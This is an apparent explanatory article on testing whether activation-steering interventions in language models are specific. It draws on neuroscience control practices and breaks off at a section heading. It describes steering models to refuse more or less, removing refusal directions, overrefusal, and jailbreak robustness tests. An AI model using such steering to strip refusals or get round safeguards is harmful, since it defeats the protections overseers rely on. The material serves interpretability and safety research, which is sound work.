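# Off-target effects of activation steering, and how to test that a steering intervention is specific

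## Activation steering and what counts as an off-target effect

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves while it runs. These methods edit the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes on its way from a prompt to the next word, and leave its weights, the fixed numbers set by training, unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse more or less often, flatter users less, or answer more briefly. A few dozen examples can be enough to build a steering intervention, and an operator can switch it off at any time. Steering has also come close to commercial use. In June 2026 Anthropic listed steering vectors among the hidden safeguards that would limit its model Claude Fable 5's help with building frontier AI, then dropped the plan within 48 hours after a public outcry, as thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

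An edit meant to change one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering for concise answers, which can also make a model seem less expert. The target behaviour is the one the intervention is meant to change, and an off-target effect is a change in any other behaviour. Researchers also call off-target effects "side effects", "collateral damage", "entanglement" or "cross-effects".

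An off-target effect need not be harmful, and whether a change counts as one depends on how the experimenter defined the target. Suppose a steered model starts refusing harmless questions along with dangerous ones. The refusals of harmless questions are an off-target effect if the target was "refuse dangerous requests", but not if it was "refuse more often". The experimenter therefore has to define the target before looking at the results.

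### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately.

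*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector that carries information between layers as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. At any depth, the stream for one token is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The activation h is the vector the model holds for one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers, h has 4,096 numbers.

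Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and so does a vector that a researcher adds. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more things than that, some of their directions must overlap, and these overlaps are one source of off-target effects.

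### Adding and removing a direction

The commonest intervention adds a fixed vector to the activation:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength, or dose. A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. The other basic intervention removes a direction:

h' = h − (v·h)v

This version requires v to have length 1. The dot product v·h (multiply matching entries, then sum) then measures how much of v is in h, and subtracting that much of v from h leaves no component along v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) applies both operations to refusal directions, and reports that adding one makes a model refuse more and removing one makes it refuse less. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while removal subtracts however much of v each activation already contains, so removal has no strength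 to choose.

The equations don't specify where or how often to apply the edit, and practice varies. *VIAS* (2026) adds its vector at every step as the model generates the answer, while Ong and colleagues also steer the prompt tokens. Joad and colleagues edit one layer when adding a direction but all layers when removing it.

A value of α also means little on its own. With directions of length 1, Joad and colleagues used α = 100 on one Gemma model and α = 2.5 on a Llama model. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the length of the models' activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that the average activation length at the layer they steered was about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Adding a vector of length 10 is therefore a small change in that Qwen model and a large one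 in that Llama model. For this reason, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation's length.

### Where directions come from

Most steering directions come from a subtraction. The researcher collects examples that show the behaviour and matching examples that do not, records the activations for both, and averages the differences:

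v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Raj, for instance, pairs each prompt with two opposed answers, one sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and one not, and averages over 900 such pairs. Joad and colleagues use 32 prompts that a model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. What the two sets have in common cancels out, so v keeps every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones. If the sycophantic answers are longer, v will also contain a component for longer answers.

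A second way to get v is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart by a weighted sum of their entries, and use its weights. A probe can separate the sets very well and still make a poor steering direction, because it is trained only to detect the behaviour, and adding its weights to the activations may not cause that behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes an encoder that turns h into a long list z, mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds h by summing one fixed vector per feature, each multiplied by its entry in z, plus a constant. To steer with feature j, the researcher adds α times that feature's decoder vector to the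 stream. The autoencoders that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used have between 16,000 and 65,000 features. Researchers label features afterwards, usually by collecting the passages that activate a feature most strongly and naming what those passages have in common.

Steering may not require an autoencoder. Each MLP neuron already adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) found that these vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

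People call such directions interpretable because each has a human-readable name, taken from the contrast that produced it, the class its probe detects, or the label on its feature. This naming relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction and the concept's intensity as distance along it. But a direction's name may not predict what steering with it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned up a Qwen feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top passages. At moderate strength, the model dropped its disclaimers and took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though often not a fully coherent one. Part of the problem is the labelling method. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoder features steer far better when the labels come from a different procedure than the usual one. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do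 Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a single vector that steers four different tasks at four different strengths, and no relabelling would give that vector one correct name. A direction's name is best treated as a guess about what adding it will do, and even a correct guess doesn't cover what else will change.

### A two-feature example

Two dimensions are enough to show how an off-target effect arises. Take an activation h = (2, 1), a steering direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and a dose α = 1.5. Addition gives

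h' = (2, 1) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.9, 2.2)

The reading along v rises from 2 to 3.5, as intended. Now suppose that a later layer uses a second feature, which it reads along f = (0, 1). That reading also rises, from 1 to 2.2, although the intervention did not target it. Adding αv changes the reading along any direction f by α(f·v). Here f·v = 0.8, so the change is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

Lowering the steering strength does not help much. Halving it halves the rise in both f and the target, so f still rises 0.8 times as much as the target. Removing v from h also affects f. It leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the reading along f falls from 1 to −0.6. Only a feature perpendicular to v is unaffected. For example, the reading along (−0.8, 0.6) is −1 before steering, after addition and after removal.

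A real model has so many dimensions that random directions are almost perpendicular to any given v, but directions for related behaviours overlap. Overlap is usually measured by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. Among directions that Joad and colleagues built for 11 kinds of refusal, typical cosines were 0.4 to 0.6. *VIAS* also notes that different values can produce similar steering vectors.

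The toy example also omits the nonlinear transformations in later layers, which can shift a feature even if it is perpendicular to v where the researcher adds v. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering directions explains at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affects another. Overlap is a reason to expect off-target effects, but researchers have to run the steered model to measure them.

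### Efficacy and two kinds of specificity

Efficacy is how far steering moves the target behaviour. It is the easiest property to measure, and papers report it most reliably. Specificity is harder to measure, partly because the word covers two separate claims.

Behavioural specificity is the degree to which only the target behaviour changes. Attribution specificity is evidence that the effect comes from what the steering direction represents, and that a comparable disturbance would not have produced it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists other possible explanations for a successful result: the direction might disrupt the model broadly, carry an artefact of how the researcher built it, or make the model contradict the user whatever the user says. The usual check is to apply a control direction, such as a random vector, in the same way and see whether the target behaviour changes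 as much.

An intervention can produce the intended effect (efficacy) without that effect being specific to the vector used (attribution specificity). *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.824 on a normalised scale of effect, and none of the four comparison vectors scored above 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, while three comparison vectors built from real structure in the model scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only 0.175, so a researcher who used it as the only comparison would have concluded that the effect was specific to the intended vector.

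An intervention can also show one kind of specificity without the other. Raj's steering directions clearly beat random vectors, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors with a matched effect on unrelated text, which is good evidence of attribution specificity. But some of the same interventions damaged abilities that the selection procedure had not protected. Luo and colleagues report the opposite case. They steered a Qwen model against sycophancy and tested it on 64 facts, each posed once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. On one of their two scoring methods, steering helped when the user was wrong and did no appreciable harm when the user was right, which is a narrow pass on behavioural specificity. However, the direction did not pass their full comparison with control directions.

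Which failure matters more depends on the purpose of the steering. For deployment, behavioural specificity comes first, because users will encounter side effects whatever their cause. Attribution specificity is needed to conclude that a model represents honesty along a certain direction. It is also somewhat useful in deployment, because an effect with an unknown cause is harder to trust on untested inputs.

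*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides behavioural specificity into three parts. Its main example is overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering is meant to make the model answer more of these requests.

- General specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities, such as fluent writing, factual knowledge and arithmetic.
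- Control specificity means that it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. Here the model should still refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. (The name has nothing to do with control directions.)
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours survive a shift in the inputs. The model should still refuse the bomb request when it arrives inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards.

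The measurement for each part is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same test. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks and found that eight included a check of general specificity, two included at least a partial check of control specificity, and none included a check of robust specificity. In their own experiments, steering mostly passed the first two checks and failed the third.

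### KL divergence

Testing behaviours one at a time can miss a change that nobody thought to test for. Many papers therefore add an overall measure of how far steering has moved the model's output, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Let P(x) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to next token x, and Q(x) the probability that the steered model gives to it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

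with the sum running over all possible tokens. In words, it is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by how likely each token was before steering. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the unsteered model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and steering shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.092 with natural logarithms. Swapping the roles of P and Q gives about 0.105, so the order matters.

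Luo and colleagues measure off-target change by averaging this quantity over neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. They choose a separate α for each direction so that the average falls between 0.09 and 0.11. A steering direction and its controls therefore cause about the same amount of off-target change. Matching their lengths would not ensure this, since two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts.

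A low KL divergence is limited evidence that a steering intervention is specific. The model's ranking of off-target outputs can change even when the divergence is low, so *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) tracks that ranking separately. The divergence also depends on the choice of prompts. If steering stops a model from refusing to help with weapons but leaves its answers to cooking questions exactly the same, the divergence measured on cooking questions is zero.

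## How neuroscientists test whether a manipulation is specific

Neuroscientists have long switched cells on and off in living brains, and some have written about what went wrong. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe an experiment one of them ran to test whether mossy cells, a type of neuron in the hippocampus, influence aggression in mice. The experimenter gave these cells an engineered receptor designed to respond to one particular drug, gave the mice the drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram, and put them through a standard test of aggression against an intruder. These mice were less aggressive than control mice that carried only a fluorescent marker, which seemed to show that mossy cells inhibit aggression.

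The experimenter then stained the brains for cFos, a protein that neurons produce after intense activity. The protein appeared in the mossy cells, as expected, but also densely throughout the hippocampus, in neurons that had no receptor for the drug. Rodents often show this pattern after a seizure, and the videos confirmed that some of the mice had mild seizures while facing the intruder. They probably fought less because their muscles were jerking.

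Activating the mossy cells did reduce aggression, but it was a mistake to conclude that these cells control aggression. Lewis and colleagues call this the fallacy of the converse. If a circuit controls aggression, changing its activity will change aggressive behaviour, but a change in aggressive behaviour doesn't show that the circuit controls it. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with steering, because a vector that makes a model incoherent could also lower its sycophancy score without being an honesty vector.

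### Silencing one area can disable another

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports a side effect that is much harder to spot than seizures, which are visible on video. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward of water. Each rat settles on its own precise sequence of paw movements, and rats keep the skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the favoured paw, it severely disrupted the skill. They later permanently destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links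 to Behavior*, this comparison began by accident, when an injection damaged one rat's cortex and Bence Ölveczky, who led the team, decided to destroy that part completely and see what happened.

In five other rats, the researchers used light to activate the motor cortex. The activation was too weak to move the animals at rest, but it also disrupted their lever presses.

Silencing the motor cortex affects this skill even though rats can do without that area. Otchy and colleagues could find out why by studying zebra finches, because anatomists have mapped the circuit that controls their song. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, and when the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much as before. They also silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds. These birds typically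 sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become something like the babble of a young bird, or of an adult that has lost its HVC.

The next step was to destroy Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the damage covered more than 80% of Nif, background activity in HVC dropped at once and came back over several hours. The song had recovered by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during song had recovered by the third. So HVC can produce a song without Nif, but not reliably in the first hours after losing input from Nif.

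Otchy and colleagues distinguish permissive circuits from instructive ones. A permissive circuit must be active for a behaviour to occur, but supplies none of the information behind it. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the animal can't get elsewhere. Temporarily silencing either kind can abolish the behaviour, so we can't tell from that experiment alone which kind a circuit is. Ölveczky told Scientific American that there was a danger of overinterpreting other studies, though he did not want to call them wrong.

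### Controls for the procedure itself

Much of this research uses optogenetics. Researchers put the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, often with a virus, and switch those neurons on or off with light from an optical fibre. Any of these steps might change behaviour on its own. *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (Allen, Singer and Boyden, 2015) lists the ways this can happen and the controls that detect them.

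The basic control is a group of animals that receive a virus carrying a fluorescent marker but no light-sensitive protein. Large amounts of any foreign protein can harm or kill a neuron, and the marker-only animals show how much of an effect comes from this damage. The match is imperfect because the marker floats inside the cell, while the light-sensitive protein sits in its membrane. A closer control is a mutated version of the light-sensitive protein that folds normally but doesn't respond to light. In drug-based experiments such as the mossy-cell study, the control animals lack the drug-sensitive receptor, and giving them the drug shows what it does by itself.

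Control animals that have the marker but not the light-sensitive protein should also get the light. Light can warm brain tissue by a fraction of a degree or more, which makes some kinds of neuron more active. Animals may also be distracted by the light if they can see it. If the control animals behave differently when the light is on, something other than the light-sensitive protein is causing the change.

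A drug can also spread beyond its target. Otchy and colleagues worried that muscimol had spread from Nif into HVC, which would have made their result trivial. They injected the same dose at a site 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the birds sang normally.

These controls are neuroscience's closest equivalent to the control directions used in steering research. They test attribution specificity, not behavioural specificity. The mossy-cell experiment had sound marker-only controls.

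### Recording at the site and beyond it

Experimenters who silence a patch of cortex usually assume that the neurons inside it go quiet and the activity of neurons outside it doesn't change. They can test this by recording from both groups.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight ways of silencing a small patch of mouse cortex and measured how far the light and the silencing spread. Blue light fell to half its intensity 0.135 millimetres to the side of the beam's centre. With most methods, when activity at the centre was down by 90%, the silencing was still at half strength about a millimetre away, in a brain about 10 millimetres long. Stray light can't explain all of this, because activity also fell where the light was too weak to trigger the light-sensitive neurons. The better explanation is that cortical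 neurons excite one another, so silencing some deprives their neighbours of input. Confining the light-sensitive protein to a small spot reduced the distance to about half a millimetre.

Silencing part of a monkey's cortex can change the activity of nearby neurons in different directions. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) silenced a small part of the primary visual cortex in two macaques and recorded about 0.3 millimetres away. There, 214 single neurons or small clusters responded differently to an image when the silencing light was on. Of these, 42.5% were suppressed at every level of image contrast, 8.9% became more active at every level, and the rest became more active at some contrasts and less active at others.

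The monkeys had to detect a striped pattern that was sometimes very faint. Across sessions and contrasts, silencing made detection significantly worse in 31.6% of cases and significantly better in 26.3%. The results were clearer when Andrei and colleagues sorted the sessions by how neighbouring neurons had responded. In the ten sessions where most neighbours were purely suppressed, the monkeys reported the faintest pattern 9.3% of the time with the light on and 19.5% with it off. In the other eleven sessions, the light made no reliable difference. The evidence for this link is modest (21 sessions, p = 0.04), but an experimenter who had recorded only at the target could not have explained why the same manipulation helped on some days and hurt on others.

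### Doses, durations and effects that fade

Testing a single dose doesn't show whether side effects begin at a lower or higher dose than the intended effect. Lewis and colleagues limit their conclusion about the mossy cells to the dose they used, and a smaller dose might have activated the cells without causing seizures. Otchy and colleagues varied the dose, and even the rat given the weakest muscimol solution lost its skill, which makes it less likely that the loss was due to too high a dose. Two rats that received two and four times the usual volume barely pressed the lever. In optogenetics, the dose can be the brightness of the light or, as Allen and colleagues suggest, the share of target cells that took up the virus, which naturally varies between animals.

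Testing a range of doses can also reveal effects that change direction. One method that Li and colleagues tested silences the cortex indirectly, by using light to excite inhibitory neurons. As they turned up the light, the inhibitory neurons at first fired less, because they depend on input from the excitatory neurons that they suppress, and that input was disappearing. Stronger light made the inhibitory neurons fire more only after most of the excitatory activity had gone. An experimenter who tested only one brightness could have reported either result, and a line drawn through two would also have been misleading.

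How long a manipulation lasts also matters. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment in which silencing part of the hippocampus for 30 minutes, but not briefly, led mice to rely on another brain region, the anterior cingulate, to remember which places to fear. Ending a manipulation can also affect neurons. Li and colleagues found that when four seconds of silencing ended, excitatory neurons rebounded to more than 30% above their normal firing rate.

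*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) reports the clearest case of an effect that fades. Two macaques watched a field of moving dots and judged whether the overall motion was left or right. On half the trials, red light suppressed a cluster of neurons that prefer one of these directions. During the first 500 trials of a session, the monkeys chose that direction less often, as if the motion towards it had been weaker by 3.5 percentage points. Later in the session the shift was 0.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the light was still suppressing the neurons. In the trials the researchers analysed, it reduced the neurons' firing by 28% early in the session and by 40% later.

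The monkeys also showed a faster kind of compensation. Even early in a session, the light had little effect on their choices when the dots stayed on screen longer than about 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suspect that downstream areas start to rely on other neurons, but they don't know what triggers the switch. Learning from mistakes is an unlikely explanation, because the monkeys earned slightly more reward on trials with the light on.

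Most sessions showed no reliable effect on behaviour when each was analysed as a whole. Someone who looked only at those averages might have concluded, contrary to a large body of earlier work, that these neurons don't matter for judging motion.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

Silencing experiments test whether a brain area is necessary for a behaviour, and stimulation experiments test whether activity there is sufficient to produce or shift it. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews both kinds of evidence for the auditory cortex. In one cited study that used both methods, silencing the auditory cortex impaired discrimination of complex sounds but not simple ones, and stimulating it biased the animals' choices.

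A necessity test can miss an area that matters. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. The primer *Methods matter* reports that permanent damage to either one causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one, so each would look dispensable if tested separately. A necessity test can also exaggerate an area's role, as the finches with a silenced Nif show. Sufficiency tests are limited because they show what a set of neurons can do when someone activates them artificially, which may not be what they normally do.

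Even when an experiment clearly shows that a brain area is necessary for a task, the effect of silencing it may not be specific to that task. Suppose that silencing area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. Area A may be specialised for task 1, or task 1 may be harder and so more easily impaired by any disturbance of the brain. Researchers can rule out the second explanation with a double dissociation, which requires another area, B, whose silencing impairs task 2 and spares task 1. If task 1 were just more fragile, silencing B could not impair task 2 without also impairing task 1.

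Slonina and colleagues describe an example in which cooling the anterior auditory field left cats unable to tell temporal patterns of sound apart but still able to locate sounds. Cooling the posterior auditory field did the reverse. Together, the two results rule out general damage as the explanation for either deficit, which neither result could do alone.

However, a double dissociation doesn't reveal what either part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari game console, which engineers understand completely. For the lesion study, they simulated the processor's 3,510 transistors, removed one at a time, and checked whether the machine could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made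 no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for exactly one game.

By the logic of lesion studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be a Donkey Kong transistor, one that only Space Invaders needs would be a Space Invaders transistor, and the pair would make a perfect double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a given game happens to depend on some of them and not on others. The pattern would probably not carry over to another game. They suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor could repeat a single mathematical operation, because each game uses many operations at once. Most behaviours that people want to steer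 also use many operations at once.

### Batteries of tasks and descriptive reports

A score on one task can change for many reasons. Lewis and colleagues imagine a manipulation that makes rats press a lever for cocaine less often. Cocaine may have become less rewarding, the rats may be less attentive, or the manipulation may have changed how cocaine acts on their bodies. A battery of simple tasks can distinguish some of these explanations. In the mossy-cell experiment, a test of ordinary movement might have revealed the seizures before anyone drew a conclusion about aggression.

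The tasks in a battery also have to measure what the experimenter thinks they measure. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals have to tell a rising tone from a falling one. If the two tones cover the same range of pitches, damage to the auditory cortex severely impairs performance. If the ranges overlap only partly, the deficit is mild, because the animal can use the first or last pitch without detecting which way the tone moved.

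Sometimes researchers can catch a misleading measurement just by watching the animals. One of the three researchers who wrote the mossy-cell paper ran an experiment that paired a sound with an electric shock from the floor. Some of the animals learned to cling to the wall and drop back down when the sound stopped. They hung motionless, so automated scoring would probably have counted them as frozen with fear.

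Lewis and colleagues also ask researchers to report what the animals did separately from what it might mean. "Animals spent more time in the chamber where we stimulated the circuit" is a result, while "the circuit conveys a positive signal" is an interpretation. Researchers easily confuse the two when each field has its own habits. For example, when a manipulation makes an animal freeze less at a cue it associates with shock, researchers tend to write about memory if they manipulated the hippocampus and about fear if they manipulated the amygdala.

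They put the burden of proof on researchers who claim that a circuit is specific to a behaviour, rather than requiring a fixed list of controls, because experiments differ too much. These researchers should work out what else could have changed the score and test for it, and failing to find a confound is not evidence of specificity. The same applies to steering. A side-effect test with 20 prompts that finds no significant change may have missed a large one. An equivalence test is more informative, because a positive result means that the change is smaller than a tolerance the researcher has stated.

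### Counterparts in steering

Most of these standards translate into steering experiments quite directly.

| Standard in neuroscience | Error it catches | Counterpart in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with the marker but no light-sensitive or drug-sensitive protein | Effects of the virus, the surgery or the foreign protein | A vector built by the same procedure from scrambled labels |
| The same light, heat or drug in control animals | Effects of the disturbance itself | A random vector, matched in length or in KL divergence, at the same layer and tokens |
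| Recording at the site and beyond it | Spread to circuits outside the target | Readings at later layers along directions for other behaviours |
| Graded doses | Side effects that begin early, and effects that reverse | Several values of α, with the target and other behaviours scored at each |
| Separate scores for early and late trials | Compensation that an average hides | Separate scores for early and late parts of long answers and conversations |
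| Silencing and stimulation | Confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient | Removing the direction, and adding it |
| Double dissociation | General damage that shows up first in the more fragile task | Two directions and two behaviours, where each direction moves only its own |
| Battery of tasks | Another behaviour that explains the change, such as a seizure | Tests of fluency, knowledge and related safety behaviours |
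| Watching the animals | An automated score that counts the wrong thing | Reading a sample of the steered answers |
| Descriptive reporting | A claim wider than the measurement | "Refused 30% fewer of these prompts", and not "became less cautious" |

Double dissociation is the least familiar of these in steering, and it would take little work to run. Suppose that adding a refusal direction changes a model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points and its sycophancy score by almost nothing. The direction might be specific, or the sycophancy test might be too insensitive to detect a change. If adding a sycophancy direction changes the sycophancy score but not the refusal rate, that rules out the second explanation. It still wouldn't show that either direction is named correctly, as the example of the Donkey Kong transistors shows.

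### Where the analogy fails

In several ways, a language model is a better experimental subject than an animal. Neuroscientists can't observe the same mouse with and without a manipulation at the same moment, so they compare different animals, or the same animal at different times. With a model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without steering and hold everything else fixed, including the random numbers used to sample each word. Any difference between the two answers then comes from the steering, not from individual variation, recovery from surgery or practice between tests.

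Steering also delivers the vector αv to exactly the layer and tokens the researcher chose, whereas in the experiments of Fetsch and colleagues, the amount of suppression varied widely from session to session and even from trial to trial. If steering fails to change behaviour, faulty delivery can't be the reason, so controls for it are mostly unnecessary. Controls for the disturbance itself are still needed, because a large vector can disrupt a model regardless of what the vector represents.

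Testing a steered model also takes far fewer resources than testing an animal. Otchy and colleagues studied one skill in rats and one in finches, while a researcher can test a steered model on thousands of behaviours. However, if 1,000 behaviours are unchanged and the researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, about 50 will appear to have changed by chance. The researcher therefore has to correct for the number of tests or confirm the apparent changes on new prompts.

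Off-target effects are harder to rule out in steering than they were in the finches. The finches recovered because HVC adjusted to the loss of its input over hours and days. A model's weights are fixed while it runs, so its later layers can't adjust in that way and remain in the same position as HVC just after Nif was silenced. If removing a direction breaks a behaviour, the direction may have carried information that the behaviour needs, or the later layers may just work badly without an input that they had throughout training. Comparison with permanent lesions separated these possibilities in the finches, but a direct equivalent for a model would require retraining it with the direction removed.

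The most important limit is that a manipulation can reach the right site and still engage more than the intended computation. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, give one reason. The activity of 100 neurons could vary in 100 independent ways, but because neurons are correlated, it mostly stays within a much smaller set of patterns, which they call a manifold. A manipulation that pushes activity outside the manifold puts the circuit in a state it would not reach naturally. Shenoy and Kao say that optogenetic and electrical stimulation generally do this unless the experimenter designs them to stay within the manifold. Adding αv to an activation isn't designed to stay within a manifold either, and at a high dose it may well produce an activation that no prompt would.

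Staying within the manifold would not be enough to make steering specific. Every later layer can read from the residual stream, so the vector may affect the intended computation and several others. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages as a steering researcher, since they could copy their processor exactly, remove any transistor with certainty and repeat the test as often as they liked. They still found transistors that wrongly appeared specific to one game.

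Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that their standards matter less for treatment. If the manipulation that stops rats pressing a lever for cocaine also reduces cocaine use in patients, a clinician has little reason to care whether it acts on cocaine-taking specifically. The important question is whether its harms outweigh its benefits. A company that steers a deployed model can likewise accept side effects that do little damage. But it can't weigh harms it hasn't measured, so, like a neuroscientist, it still needs the battery of tasks.

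## Control directions and what they rule out

How much a control direction rules out depends on how the researcher builds it. A random vector matches the steering direction only in size, so it is easy to outperform. A vector built from the same examples with scrambled labels is much harder to outperform, because it differs from the steering direction in little besides the labels.

Luo and colleagues tried most of the available controls on a single direction. They built it from pairs of sycophantic and anti-sycophantic answers, added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, and tested it on 128 two-choice items. The score is the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Steering raised this score by 4.23 on average. They then tested 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds, with pass criteria fixed in advance.

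### Equal length is not equal dose

The simplest control is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. If it changes the behaviour just as much, then any disturbance of that size has the effect, and the effect can't be attributed to the concept the steering vector is named after.

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Qwen3-14B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, the same figure Luo and colleagues measured. Outperforming random vectors therefore shows only that a steering direction works better than directions almost unrelated to it.

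Even that comparison is unfair if the random vectors are a smaller dose. The formula for KL divergence shows why equal length doesn't prevent this. Suppose a researcher adds αv just before the model's final step, which turns the activation into one logit per token. The logit of token x then changes by αδ(x), where δ(x) depends on v but not on α. If P(x) is the token's probability before steering, its probability afterwards is

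Q(x) = P(x) exp(αδ(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(x) exp(αδ(x))

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖Q) = log Z − α Σ P(x) δ(x)

For small α, log Z is approximately α times the mean of δ plus ½α² times its variance, with each token weighted by P(x). The mean cancels, which leaves

KL ≈ ½α² Var(δ) = ½α² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures how sensitive the output is to a push along v. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that vᵀFv equals the variance of the changes in the logits. A vector that raised every logit equally would have zero variance and leave the probabilities unchanged. When the researcher steers at an earlier layer, the later layers transform the vector before it affects the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that the formula still holds if F takes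 those layers into account.

Suppose the target KL is 0.1 and two directions of length 1 have vᵀFv = 4 and vᵀFv = 1. For the first, ½α² × 4 = 0.1, so α is about 0.22. For the second, ½α² × 1 = 0.1, so α is about 0.45. Using 0.45 for both would give the first direction a KL of 0.4, four times the target.

The formula is only an approximation. For the earlier shift from 80:20 to 60:40, it gives 0.077 instead of the true 0.092. Luo and colleagues therefore matched the doses by measuring the KL directly over 16 tokens, without looking at the sycophancy scores. Once the doses match, any remaining difference in effect reflects how much of each disturbance affects the target behaviour.

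In real models, sensitivity varies widely with direction. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found that vᵀFv is around ten million times larger for the most sensitive directions than for the least sensitive, so steering strengths would have to differ by a factor of about 3,000 to give equal doses. Most directions are insensitive, and most of a random vector's length lies along them. A vector's length is therefore a poor guide to its effect. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between the length of a random disturbance and its effect on a model's prediction error.

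Raw steering strengths can also create false trends across models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that the unscaled vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer, but this trend disappeared when the researchers set each strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

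Removing a direction v from an activation h changes h by the size of v·h, which differs between directions even if they all have length 1. For example, if the activation is (2, 1), removing (0.6, 0.8) makes a change of length 2, while removing (−0.8, 0.6) makes a change of length 1. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found that in one Llama model, removing the random control directions changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as removing the direction under test.

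### Random vectors inside the main subspace

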